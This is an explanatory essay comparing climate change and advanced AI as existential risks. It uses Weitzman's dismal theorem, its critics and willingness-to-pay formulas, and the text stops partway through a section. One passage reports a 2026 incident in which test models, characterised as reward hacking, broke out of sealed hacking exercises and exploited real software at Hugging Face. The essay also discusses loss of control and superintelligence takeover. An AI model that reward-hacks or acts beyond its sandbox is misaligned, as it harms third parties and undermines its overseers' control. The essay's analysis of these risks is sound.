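# Climate change and advanced AI compared as existential risks

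## The two risks and the terms needed to compare them

Climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are both human-made risks, and some researchers regard each as a possible threat to humanity's survival. Gases from burning fuel, farming and clearing land warm the planet. Companies may build AI systems that are more capable than any person and that nobody can control. Governments, foundations and researchers have limited money and time, so they have a practical reason to compare the two risks. A comparison can also help show whether an argument from climate economics applies to AI. Since 2009 economists have argued that a small chance of extreme warming can outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis.

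Scientists can measure the causes of warming year by year, but nobody has a comparable way to measure the causes of risk from advanced AI.

### How greenhouse warming works

Sunlight warms the Earth's surface, which sends the energy back out as heat. Carbon dioxide, methane and a few other gases absorb part of that heat on its way to space. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares these gases to a blanket.

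Much confusion about climate policy comes from confusing a flow with a stock. Emissions are a flow, measured in tonnes per year, while the carbon dioxide already in the air is a stock. Oceans and plants absorb roughly half of what people emit each year, and much of the rest stays in the air for centuries. The stock can therefore keep growing after the flow stops growing, which is more or less what happened in 2025. According to *UN Emissions Gap Report* (Desdemona Despair, 2026), a reprint of the executive summary of UNEP's annual report, the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that year. That was about 0.1 billion less than in 2024, a difference well within the margin of error. Carbon dioxide in the air still rose, reaching 426.8 parts per million, compared with 278 in 1750, according to *1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破，厄尔尼诺还将推高全球气温* (潘, 2026), published by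 the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The latest annual rise was 2.8 parts per million, slightly more than the average for the decade.

Warming depends on how much carbon dioxide has accumulated in the atmosphere. According to the UNEP summary, five years of emissions at the current level add around 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and raise peak warming by around 0.1°C. That is about 40 billion tonnes a year, and about 0.5°C of warming per trillion tonnes. This relationship makes it possible to estimate a "carbon budget", the total that people can still emit before warming passes a given limit. For a limit of 1.5°C, EU Reporter gives a central estimate of 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, or about three years of emissions at the current rate.

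Cutting emissions therefore slows the warming without undoing it, whereas city smog clears within days once the traffic stops. In the most ambitious pathway that UNEP still considers available, temperatures stop rising around 2050, at about the time net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero. Bringing warming back down to 1.5°C by 2100 would then require removing some 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and storing it permanently. That is eight years' worth of present emissions, and UNEP says it is uncertain whether this can be done.

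*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, 2026) estimates that by 2025 humans had warmed the planet by 1.37°C above the 1850–1900 average, and that this warming is increasing by 0.27°C per decade. The World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) gives a higher figure, about 1.47°C for January to September 2026. That figure is based on the actual temperature of those months, which includes natural swings such as El Niño, a periodic release of heat from the Pacific. The limits in the 2015 Paris Agreement (well below 2°C, and 1.5°C if possible) refer to averages over decades, so one hot year does not breach them.

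UNEP's October 2026 report projects 2.8°C of warming by the end of the century under current policies. If countries fully delivered their latest pledges, that would fall only to 2.6°C, as RTL Today's *2.6°C guaranteed* (2026) reported. The previous year's edition, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), also projected 2.8°C under current policies, but 2.3–2.5°C under the pledges. Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the new report, blamed the worse outlook on the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and on upward revisions of past emissions.

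Warming could end up above or below this projected 2.8°C, because policies may change in either direction and scientists know climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, only as a range. A rise from 1.37°C in 2025 to 2.8°C in 2100 would average 0.19°C a decade, so the projection also assumes that warming will be clearly slower than it has been recently. Part of the recent pace, though, comes from a decline in the sunlight-reflecting particles that used to mask some of the warming.

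### Advanced AI, superintelligence and loss of control

"Advanced AI" here means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system at roughly the human level. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

In late 2026 the strongest AI systems write and debug most kinds of software, solve research problems in mathematics that specialists had failed to solve, and work for long stretches as agents, taking many steps towards a goal with little supervision. They can also find and exploit weaknesses in real computer networks. No one has built a system that beats the best people at nearly everything.

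Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down advanced AI systems. It does not require the systems to be malicious or conscious. This matters for interpreting a July 2026 incident in which models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, OpenAI had trained the models to be highly persistent and set them a series of hacking exercises inside sealed-off test environments. It removed many safeguards and left the models running for weeks with too little supervision. When tasks seemed impossible, the models kept going and ended up exploiting real flaws in software outside the test.

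Hattiangadi and colleagues argue that the July incident was reward hacking, which means performing a task in a way the designers did not intend. They think newspaper claims that the models had "gone rogue" are nonsense, because language models have no intentions. They hold OpenAI fully responsible. Even if they are right about all of this, one can still worry, because a system without intentions may be just as hard to stop as a system with them. The July incident was not a loss of control in the sense used here, however, as nothing in their account suggests that OpenAI could no longer switch the models off.

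Researchers disagree sharply about whether superintelligence is near. Hattiangadi and colleagues criticize a paper by Alan Chan and a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field. Chan's group observes that AI already does much of the work of AI research and predicts that it will do all of it by 2028. AI progress would then speed itself up, a process known as an intelligence explosion, and quickly lead to superhuman systems. The critics reply that progress depends on many things, including hardware, data and training methods, and that a bottleneck in any of them could hold up the rest. They add that nobody can describe the route to AGI, and conclude that p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, must be minuscule.

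Possible bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt a firm date for AGI, such as 2028, but a weaker reason for an estimate close to zero. If nobody knows what AGI requires, then nobody knows that it requires much more than companies already have, so this ignorance better supports a wide range of estimates. Researchers also can't settle the question by measurement, because AI has no agreed quantity, comparable to parts per million of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, that would show how far away loss of control is.

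### Existential risk and global catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. If a superintelligence took over the decisions that shape the future and people never regained the ability to overrule it, that would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe worldwide harm from which humanity might still recover. For example, repeated harvest failures on several continents in a much hotter world could kill hundreds of millions of people but leave survivors with enough land, knowledge and institutions to rebuild.

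The categories of global catastrophe and existential catastrophe can each apply to both climate change and AI. An AI-assisted attack that shut down power grids across the world for months could be a global catastrophe without being an existential one, and some researchers think that warming could indirectly cause an existential catastrophe.

A risk is existential only if it threatens to put humanity's future beyond recovery, and irreversible climate change does not necessarily do that. UNEP warns that each further fraction of a degree raises the risk of irreversible change in ice sheets, permafrost, ocean circulation and coral reefs. Hattiangadi and colleagues move directly from "catastrophic and irreversible climate change" to an existential risk. That step needs its own argument, because an ice sheet may be gone for thousands of years while the people who lived on the flooded coast, or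 their grandchildren, build new cities inland.

Why be so strict about it? Because the distinction can reverse the order of the two risks once someone starts to calculate. The standard tool is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Take two invented risks, each of which either happens or does not:

- Risk A, a 20% chance of 400 million deaths: 0.20 × 400 million = 80 million expected deaths.
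- Risk B, a 0.5% chance that all 8 billion people die: 0.005 × 8 billion = 40 million expected deaths.

Risk A looks twice as bad as Risk B if we count only people now alive. Suppose that another 100 billion people would be born over the coming centuries if humanity survived. Extinction would mean they are never born, so counting them raises the figure for Risk B to 0.005 × 108 billion, or 540 million. The figure for Risk A hardly changes, because humanity would recover and most of those people would still be born. Risk B is then almost seven times as large as Risk A.

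Two judgements are doing the work. One is ethical: how much do people who do not yet exist count? The other is the probability. Make Risk B ten times less likely, at 0.05%, and its expected toll drops to 54 million, below Risk A again. A dispute over whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in two hundred or one in two thousand can sound like hair-splitting. In a calculation like this it decides the ranking. (Deaths are also an imperfect unit, as they leave out a future in which humanity lives on with no say over its own affairs.)

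### Large, neglected, tractable

Expected value indicates how bad a risk is, but a foundation deciding where to send its next million dollars needs more information. For that decision, analysts usually consider a problem's size, its neglectedness (how little money, labour and attention it receives relative to its size) and its tractability (how much of the problem a given increase in effort solves).

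The three fit together as a product:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% increase in effort) × (% increase in effort per extra dollar)

The terms stand for size, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Neglectedness is the least intuitive. Ten million dollars raises the budget of a problem that receives $100 million a year by 10%, but raises the budget of one that receives $1 trillion by only 0.001%. If the two problems were equally large and equally tractable, the money would do ten thousand times as much good on the first. They rarely are. A problem may receive little money because nobody knows what to do about it, and then its low tractability cancels some or all of the advantage of being neglected.

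Which risk is greater and which risk deserves the next dollar are therefore separate questions, although public debate tends to treat them as one. Someone can answer "climate change" to one and "AI" to the other without contradiction.

### How the comparison became a public argument

Comparing the two risks was mostly a topic for specialists until the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face changed that. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic over safety concerns, and many warnings followed that AI might destroy humanity within a few years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier". The same month, a UN report accepted that warming would pass 1.5°C. "Humanity is speeding past the limit to avoid climate catastrophe," Secretary-General António Guterres said, as PBS reported. In October, a UNEP report confirmed that even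 the lowest pathway back to 1.5°C first peaks at around 1.7–1.8°C (Carbon Brief, *UNEP*, 2026). By 12 October, The Star had published a news story about the two risks together, *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026).

The argument is partly about whether one risk increases the other. Amodei hopes that beneficial AI will help solve the climate crisis. Hattiangadi and colleagues answer that there is little reason to expect such a system in time, and that the race to build it could cause the climate to reach a tipping point sooner. A tipping point is a threshold past which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself and is hard to restore. They cite a projection that AI will use 3% of the world's energy by 2030, with fossil fuels meeting most of the added demand.

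If AI caused 3% of today's carbon dioxide emissions, it would emit 1.2 billion tonnes a year, or 6 billion over five years. By UNEP's rule of thumb, that would raise peak warming by about three thousandths of a degree. AI's energy demand may keep growing after 2030, and any added emissions make the cuts UNEP calls for harder to achieve. Still, on these numbers AI's energy use is a small part of the climate problem, so the case for ranking climate change above AI has to depend on the size of the climate risk itself and on doubts about superintelligence.

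## Why a small chance of extreme warming can dominate the calculation

Economists long judged climate policy by comparing the cost of cutting emissions with the cost of the warming those cuts would prevent. Most of their studies recommended modest cuts at first and tighter limits in later decades, according to William Nordhaus's *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). Nordhaus, a Yale economist, built DICE, perhaps the best known of the models behind such advice. The studies focused on likely outcomes, like the 2.8°C of warming by 2100 that UNEP projects.

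The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that unlikely, extreme warming could matter more than all the other outcomes combined. He thought that nobody can learn enough about extreme warming to treat its probability as negligible, and that as warming becomes more severe, the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks.

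### Thin tails and fat tails

A curve showing the probability of each possible amount of warming is high in the middle, where the likely outcomes lie, and low at its outer ends, which are called tails. In a thin tail, probability falls exponentially or faster, so each further degree of warming divides it by at least some fixed factor. In a fat tail, it falls more slowly. The standard examples are the normal distribution, or bell curve, for thin tails and the Pareto distribution for fat ones. Pareto probabilities fall polynomially, meaning as a power of the outcome, so doubling the outcome always divides the probability by the same factor.

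In a later, less technical article, *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) fitted both curves to climate sensitivity, giving each a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of 4.5°C or more.

| Climate sensitivity of at least | Pareto (fat tail) | Normal (thin tail) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 0.00000003% |

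The two curves differ little up to 4.5°C, but at 10°C the fat tail has 20,000 times as much probability as the thin one. Most of the evidence scientists have is about moderate warming, so it can hardly show which curve is right.

### Why an unknown scale fattens the tail

Eventual warming is roughly the amount of greenhouse gas people add multiplied by how strongly the climate responds. Statisticians call such a multiplier a scale parameter because changing it stretches or shrinks the whole range of outcomes. Nobody knows its true value, and this uncertainty alone makes extreme outcomes more probable.

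In an invented example, an outcome follows a normal curve with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) that is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The chance of a result above 9 is about one in a billion if the standard deviation is 1 and about one in 740 if it is 2, which averages to roughly one in 1,500. Someone who assumed the middle value, 1.5, would get one in 32,000. Ignoring the uncertainty about the spread therefore understates the chance of an extreme result by a factor of about twenty, and almost all of the missing probability comes from the case in which the spread is wide.

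With only two candidate values, the tail is still thin in the technical sense. Weitzman lets the standard deviation, s, take any positive value. Before any evidence comes in, he makes the probability of each value proportional to s^−k, where k is the strength of prior knowledge, so larger values are less probable. Updating on n observations then turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has a tail that falls only as a power law, with exponent n + k. More evidence makes the tail steeper, but no finite amount makes it thin.

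Observations can reduce the estimated probability of extreme warming only if they contain information about extremes, and extreme events are rare in any record. There is no earlier case of a planet receiving this much carbon dioxide this quickly.

### The tail estimates of 2009

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimated that climate sensitivity was probably between 2 and 4.5°C, but could not exclude much higher values. Its report cited 22 studies, each with its own probability curve. For each study, Weitzman found the value that sensitivity had only a 5% chance of exceeding. These values averaged 7°C. He also estimated from the same studies that there was about a 1% chance of sensitivity being above 10°C.

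He then added something that the standard measure leaves out. Warming can release methane and carbon dioxide from permafrost and soils, and those gases cause more warming. The formula for climate sensitivity is

sensitivity = 1.2 / (1 − g)

where 1.2°C is the warming from doubled carbon dioxide without any feedbacks and g is the strength of the feedbacks. Research on Antarctic ice cores by Margaret Torn and John Harte suggested that the extra releases add 0.067 to g. For a central estimate of 3°C that makes little difference, as sensitivity rises to 3.6°C. But 7°C becomes 11.5°C, and 10°C becomes 22.6°C, because the denominator is already close to zero.

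After rounding down, Weitzman estimated a chance of about 5% that the world warms by more than 10°C, and about 1% that it warms by more than 20°C, over roughly two centuries with only gradual action on emissions. He called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". Climate scientists have since narrowed the range for climate sensitivity, so his figures no longer serve as forecasts.

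Nordhaus, who had begun criticizing the theorem early in 2009, objected to averaging the extreme percentiles of the 22 studies. He argued that if the studies rest on partly independent evidence, an analyst should combine their curves before reading off the extreme percentiles, since one study may exclude values that another cannot. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) replied that most climate scientists regard the studies as different models, not as repeated measurements of one thing. He conceded that 2% might be a better estimate than 5% for the probability of warming above 10°C, but he did not think this affected his argument. He was right, because the argument requires only that the probability be small, poorly known and not negligible.

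### The dismal theorem

The economic half of the argument starts from the common assumption that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to a poor society than to a rich one. Economists call this worth marginal utility and often write it as C^−η, where C is consumption, with today's level set at 1, and η is relative risk aversion, a measure of how much people dislike gambling with their living standards. Weitzman takes 2 as a plausible value of η. At that value, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable.

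Weitzman measures future consumption by its natural logarithm, so each fall of 1 divides consumption by about 2.7. As the fall gets larger, its probability shrinks polynomially, while marginal utility, the value of an extra unit of consumption, grows exponentially. If the exponent for probability, n + k, is 10 and the exponent for marginal utility, η, is 2, moving from a fall of 10 to a fall of 20 divides the probability by 2^10, or about a thousand, and multiplies marginal utility by e^20, or about 485 million. Better evidence raises n + k, so disasters must be larger before the growth in marginal utility outweighs the drop in probability, but it eventually does.

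Weitzman tracks the result through a quantity he writes as E[M], the amount of consumption that society should give up today for one guaranteed unit in the future. If the spread s were known, E[M] would be an ordinary finite number. With s unknown it is infinite. To make the problem manageable he puts a floor under consumption. The floor depends on a parameter λ, which measures how highly society values avoiding its own end, and a higher λ means a lower floor. What he calls the dismal theorem is that, for any given n and k,

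lim (λ→∞) E[M | λ] = +∞

As the value of avoiding the end of civilization rises without limit, so does the amount of consumption worth giving up today for a guaranteed unit later, however much evidence society has collected. An analyst cannot cut off the tail of the distribution at a convenient point and expect the rest to give approximately the right answer.

The infinity comes from outcomes in which people have almost nothing left to consume. A fall of 10 in log consumption leaves them with about one 22,000th of what they have now, and nobody could live on that. It is hard to say what the value of an extra unit of consumption means for a population that has already starved, so the interesting question is what happens when λ is finite.

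### What a society would pay to avoid its own end

λ is modelled on what economists call the value of a statistical life, which they infer from choices that trade money against small changes in the risk of death. If people will pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, the value is $1,000 divided by 0.0001, or $10 million. Weitzman applies the idea to a whole society. His λ is the rate at which it would trade consumption, in multiples of today's level, against the probability of catastrophe. Ordinary estimates for individuals suggest a λ of around 100. Civilization is presumably worth more than that per head, and he also tries 1,000.

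With relative risk aversion of 2, the arithmetic is short. The floor, the level of consumption at which life is no better than death, is D = 1/(1 + λ). That is about 1% of today's consumption if λ is 100 and about 0.1% if λ is 1,000. Setting the utility of death at zero, the utility of consumption C is

U(C) = 1/D − 1/C = 1 + λ − 1/C

so that today's consumption, C = 1, has a utility of exactly λ.

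Now let society face a one-off chance q of catastrophe. If it does nothing, its expected utility is (1 − q)λ. If it gives up a share w of its consumption and removes the risk completely, it keeps 1 − w for certain. The most it should pay is the w that makes the two equal:

1 + λ − 1/(1 − w) = (1 − q)λ

Subtracting λ from both sides and rearranging gives 1/(1 − w) = 1 + qλ, and therefore

w = qλ / (1 + qλ)

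This w is the society's willingness to pay. Weitzman's example uses λ = 1,000 and q = 0.005, a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life. Then qλ is 5 and w is 5/6, or about 83% of consumption, the figure he reports. With λ = 100 and the same risk, w is 0.5/1.5, or about 33%.

This formula has no fat tail. It depends only on the product of one probability and one valuation, so a tenfold error in λ distorts the result as much as a tenfold error in q. Both are hard to estimate to within a factor of ten.

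Estimates of λ are in years of consumption, so the natural reading of w is a share of one year's consumption, paid once. Spread over two centuries, a willingness to pay of 83% becomes about five years' consumption in total, or 2.5% a year, which looks more like peacetime defence spending than wartime spending.

The 83% also leaves out discounting, the practice of giving future welfare less weight than present welfare. If the catastrophe lies 200 years away and society discounts future utility by 1% a year, w drops to 41%. At 3% a year it drops to 1.3%. Such a delay is realistic because the oceans take up heat so slowly that very high temperatures would take centuries to arrive, a central point of Stand-Up Economist's *Climate change fat tails my paper with Gerard Roe*. A large enough λ does outweigh any discount rate, as Weitzman's theorem implies, but at 3% λ would have to be about 370,000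 to bring w back to 83%.

The q in the formula is the probability of catastrophe itself, whereas the 5% was the probability of warming by more than 10°C. Weitzman describes such warming as an extreme threat to civilization that would not necessarily wipe out the human species. Calculating q also requires the probability that such warming would cause the catastrophe, which his tail estimates do not provide.

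### Nordhaus on the conditions the theorem needs

Nordhaus accepts the mathematics of the dismal theorem but doubts that its conditions hold. He gives the example of planners deciding how far from a geological fault people may build. They can consider the worst earthquake in a hundred years, then in a thousand, then in ten thousand. If the safe distance rises but eventually levels off, the tail matters but there is still a best policy, which he calls weak tail dominance. If the distance keeps growing with every rarer earthquake they include, there is no best policy, which is the strong tail dominance that the dismal theorem describes.

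The strong form of dominance requires that utility fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus thinks no society values consumption that way. Suppose that $10 trillion would deflect an asteroid that might kill everyone. If utility had no lower limit, the world should pay even if the chance of impact were one in 10^20 or far smaller. Real societies accept tiny risks of complete ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive.

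The infinity also requires a fat enough tail. Nordhaus examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Wars and swings in commodity prices caused most of the worst falls. He found that large falls are fairly common, but that their probability declines too steeply with size to produce the infinity unless relative risk aversion is about 4 or more, which he considers higher than people normally show. He also used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue that climate sensitivity cannot exceed about 12°C.

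The asteroid example is a convincing argument against unbounded utility, but the evidence from national disasters is weaker. Each of those countries collapsed while the rest of the world kept trading and sending aid, and a society that had disappeared altogether would have left no output statistics for Nordhaus to collect. His ceiling on warming would help more if damage had a ceiling too. Weitzman had anticipated the argument for a ceiling on warming and argued that even if physics limited the temperature, the only limit on the harm would be the value of civilization, or perhaps of life on Earth.

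Nordhaus's most useful point may be that the theorem does not include any policy. A cost-benefit analysis compares actions, so it depends on how much each action changes the tail. If nothing could stop the very largest asteroids, they should not affect the budget for asteroid defence, however destructive they are. Emission cuts reduce the chance of extreme warming but do not eliminate it. Using the same utility function with λ = 100, halving a 0.5% risk is worth 20% of consumption, and removing it is worth 33%.

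### Pindyck on thin tails and large damages

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010), Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked whether the fatness of the tail is the right thing to argue about. He compared a fat-tailed Pareto curve with a thin-tailed exponential one, giving each about a 10% chance that warming reaches 4.5°C. The chance of 10°C or more is then 4.1% on the fat-tailed curve and 0.67% on the thin-tailed one. He assumed severe damages, with consumption falling to 1/(1 + T) of its original level at T degrees of warming, so that 10°C destroys 91% of it.

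Expected marginal utility determines the benefit of limiting warming. With relative risk aversion of 2, it is 13 for the thin tail and infinite for the fat one. Pindyck then stops marginal utility from rising beyond a chosen temperature, reasoning that zero consumption means death, which is very bad but not infinitely bad. This makes both results finite, and which tail gives the larger one depends on where he puts the cap. With a cap at 6°C, his formulas give about 11 for the thin tail and 9 for the fat one. With a cap at 15°C, they give 13 and 17.

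A thin-tailed distribution of warming can make a stronger case for action than a fat-tailed one. Pindyck's two curves match at about 4.5°C, and the thin-tailed curve has less probability above that point but more just below it, which makes warming of 2 or 3°C considerably more likely. Once a cap stops the extremes from getting any worse, the bad but unexceptional outcomes carry more weight in the calculation. Pindyck concludes that insurance against a climate catastrophe can be worth buying even without a fat tail, provided that the catastrophe has a significant probability and averting it brings a large benefit.

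Capping the temperature avoids an infinite expected loss, but it gives policymakers little guidance, because raising the cap from 6°C to 15°C reverses the ranking and nobody knows where the cap belongs.

### Weitzman's answer, and what is left of the argument

Weitzman considered the infinity itself unimportant, calling it "a side show". A modeller can remove it by bounding the utility function, truncating the distribution or setting a value for λ. The result is then a large finite number that depends on how the modeller removed the infinity, and Weitzman wanted economists to worry about that dependence.

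Weitzman's favourite illustration was DICE. Its damage formula, extended to 10°C of warming, gives a loss of only 19% of output. If the economy grows by 2% a year for two centuries, that loss leaves people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times, which is equivalent to annual growth of 1.9%. With a loss that small, almost no probability of extreme warming would be alarming. Pindyck's formula gives a loss of 91% at the same temperature. Both formulas are guesses, and Weitzman acknowledges that Nordhaus never meant his for such high temperatures. Even without uncertainty, changing a model's assumptions can greatly change the policy it recommends. When Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson changed DICE so that wealth made up less easily for climate damage, it recommended considerably stricter emission cuts.

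Weitzman also argued that a policymaker who gives even odds to a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed analysis should lean towards caution rather than average their recommendations, because the consequences of being wrong are so unequal. The formula for w supports this. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.5%, another puts it at zero, and both are equally credible. The combined chance is 0.25%, and with λ = 1,000 society should pay up to 71% of consumption, much closer to the first adviser's 83% than to zero. The weakness of this reasoning is that it favours whichever adviser describes the worst disaster. It is reasonable only if λ is finite and the advisers must justify their probabilities.

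Neither critic thinks that economists can ignore extreme outcomes. In Nordhaus's terms, weak tail dominance is enough for the worst cases to determine climate policy, and the 33% and 83% above come from a catastrophe with a single ordinary probability. The policy therefore still depends on the worst cases if the infinity is removed. Setting q to zero is also a guess, and a cost-benefit study that leaves out the worst cases in effect does this.

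The same calculation could also apply to other catastrophes. Weitzman listed about half a dozen, including "runaway computer systems". Pindyck points out that if the world faced twelve potential catastrophes and would pay 10% of its income to avoid each one taken alone, the payments would add up to 120% of income. The formula for w gives a lower total. A willingness to pay 10% means that qλ is one ninth. Twelve such risks raise it to four thirds, so the most that society should pay to remove them all is 57% of income, or less than 5% for each.

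## Applying the same calculation to advanced AI

Weitzman named runaway computer systems as a candidate for the dismal theorem but never analysed them. His other candidates were biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear proliferation and strangelets, a hypothetical form of matter that might swallow the Earth. He thought each candidate might deserve its own cost-benefit analysis. He also thought none was nearly as critical as climate change, though he allowed that this was perhaps "little more than raw intuition".

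### Judging an unprecedented risk

Weitzman compared catastrophes by how much people know about them. He used n + k from his theorem, where more observations (n) or stronger prior knowledge (k) lower the estimated probability of extreme disasters.

He applied this test to two items on his list. Asteroids have a high n, because astronomers know something about their orbits and how often large ones have hit Earth. He put the chance of warming above 20°C within two centuries at roughly 10,000 times the chance of a giant impact. Genetically modified crops have a high k. Wild plants are the product of millions of years of natural selection among countless combinations of genes, so a plant altered to suit people is unlikely to overrun them. Climate change, which he considered unprecedented, has a low n and a low k.

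Weitzman did not score AI, but his criterion puts it near climate change or below it. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so n is close to zero for the systems that matter here. A high k would require a well-tested theory, comparable to the natural-selection argument, of why a system more capable than people could not stop them from switching it off, and no such theory exists. Nordhaus observed early on that risks such as runaway computers and "enslavement by advanced robots" may be even more uncertain than global warming, because biology and technology have fewer well-understood constants than geophysics (quoted in Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*). He meant this as an objection to the dismal theorem, which he thought applied to far too many things.

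In *How does climate stack up against other worst-case scenarios?*, published six years after the theorem, Wagner and Weitzman (2015) dismissed the possibility of robots taking over the world. They wrote that it "certainly hasn't happened before" and that, if forced to give a probability, they would call it "very, very small". They grouped it with strangelets, for which physicists had calculated upper limits on the probability ranging from 0.0000002% to 0.002%.

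The fact that an event has never happened is good evidence that it is unlikely only if it has had chances to happen. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a simple rule from probability theory, the chance of a first disaster on the next occasion is 1/(N + 2) after N safe ones. After 998 safe superintelligences, the rule would give 0.1%. After none, it gives one half, which reflects the lack of data and is not a forecast. The physicists calculated their limits for strangelets, but nobody had a comparable calculation for AI.

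The dismissal also reverses Weitzman's earlier reasoning. In 2009 he treated the lack of a precedent for today's emissions as a reason for alarm. By 2015 he and Wagner were stressing that climate change does have a precedent, because carbon dioxide was last at today's level over 3 million years ago, when seas were up to 20 metres higher. Although a precedent can show that a danger is real, a danger without one may still be real.

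A low n + k means that nobody can be confident that the probability of an AI catastrophe is tiny, not that a catastrophe is likely. Wagner and Weitzman may have made a reasonable guess for 2015. Experience since then has been of limited help in estimating the risk from systems that people can't switch off. Researchers learned something from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but only about systems that people can still control by switching them off.

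### From a probability to a price

The formula for willingness to pay, w = qλ/(1 + qλ), applies to any catastrophe that destroys society with probability q. As before, λ is the value society places on its survival, in multiples of a year's consumption.

| Chance of catastrophe, q | w if λ = 100 | w if λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% |
| 5% | 83% | 98% |
| 10% | 91% | 99% |

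With λ = 100, increasing the risk from 0.1% to 1% raises w by 41 percentage points, while increasing it from 5% to 10% raises w by only 8. The result therefore depends much more on whether the risk is 0.1% or 1% than on whether it is 5% or 10%. A payment of 50%, spread over a decade, is about 5% of consumption a year.

These are prices for removing the whole risk, which is not an available option. For partial reductions, the same utility function with λ = 100 implies that spending 1% of a year's consumption is worthwhile if it lowers q by at least 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. That is a hundredth of the risk if the risk is 1%, and a tenth if it is 0.1%.

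Weitzman ended his discussion of climate policy by asking the same question of any programme to thin the tail: what does it cost, and "how much of the bad fat does it remove"? Climate scientists can give a rough answer because they can convert tonnes of avoided emissions into fractions of a degree, but nobody can yet convert a billion dollars of AI safety research into a change in q.

### A tail and a single probability

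The formula is the same for both risks, but the arguments that lead to q are different. Warming can take any value over a wide range, and the harm grows with it. Weitzman's argument is about how quickly the probability falls at extreme levels of warming. The AI argument usually concerns an event that either happens or doesn't, and the worst case is that everyone dies or permanently loses control of the future. That loss is bounded, and Weitzman counts any distribution with a limit on its outcomes as thin-tailed, so the dismal theorem in its strict form does not apply to AI described in this way.

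This does little to weaken the case for worrying about AI, which does not need an infinite expected loss and is unaffected by objections to fat tails, such as Nordhaus's ceiling on climate sensitivity. But it does lose one of Weitzman's best arguments. Uncertainty about the scale of the climate's response makes extreme warming more probable. For a single yes-or-no event, uncertainty about its probability q adds nothing, because only the average of q matters, so the whole case depends on defending an estimate of that average. Someone who gives even odds to a 0.1% risk and a 10% risk should pay the same as someone who is certain the risk is 5.05%, which is 83% of consumption when λ is 100.

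For climate change, q is the chance of extreme warming multiplied by the chance that such warming would be terminal. Wagner and Weitzman estimated about a 10% chance of eventual warming above 6°C, which they regarded as an indisputable planetary catastrophe. If one in a hundred such worlds ended in extinction, q would be 0.1% and w would be 9%. If one in ten did, q would be 1% and w would be 50%.

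A comparison based on q alone also leaves out most of the harm climate economists count. Warming of 2 or 3°C does great harm short of extinction, and it is far more probable. AI could also do serious but limited harm, but the argument about superintelligence depends almost entirely on the possibility of total loss.

### How much risk the benefits of AI could justify

Burning fossil fuels has benefits too, and economists count losing them as the cost of cutting emissions. The benefits of AI may exceed everything the economy now produces, and they come from the same capabilities as the danger. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting for those benefits.

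In Jones's simpler model, each year of running advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and has a probability δ of killing everyone. Jones values a year of an American's life at $250,000, about six times what the average American consumes in a year. Running AI for another year is worthwhile as long as δ times the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is less than the 10% gain. If δ is 1%, society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. That value starts at six and rises as people get richer, so how long society should run AI depends on how fast it rises.

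If utility is logarithmic, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The value of a year of life then rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before society should stop, which takes 40 years and involves a one-in-three chance of extinction. With relative risk aversion of 2, the value Weitzman used, a year of life is worth 7C − 1 years' consumption, where C is consumption relative to today's. This reaches the stopping point of ten when C is 1.57, so society should stop after about four and a half years, having run a 4% risk of extinction. If δ is 2%, the stopping point falls to five. Society should then never start, because a year of life is already worth six years' consumption today.

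Jones calls the values of δ "completely made up", and the result depends heavily on them. Raising δ from 1% to 2% a year can change the answer from 40 years of AI to none. The answer also depends on who is choosing. By the same formula, a year of life for someone who consumes half as much as the average American is worth only 2.5 years' consumption, and that person would accept a risk of up to 4% a year. Jones concludes more generally that poorer people have more reason to gamble. Most of the world is poorer than the United States, so a policy that suits Americans may look too cautious elsewhere.

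In his second model, society faces the risk of extinction once, when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the largest chance of extinction that society should accept.

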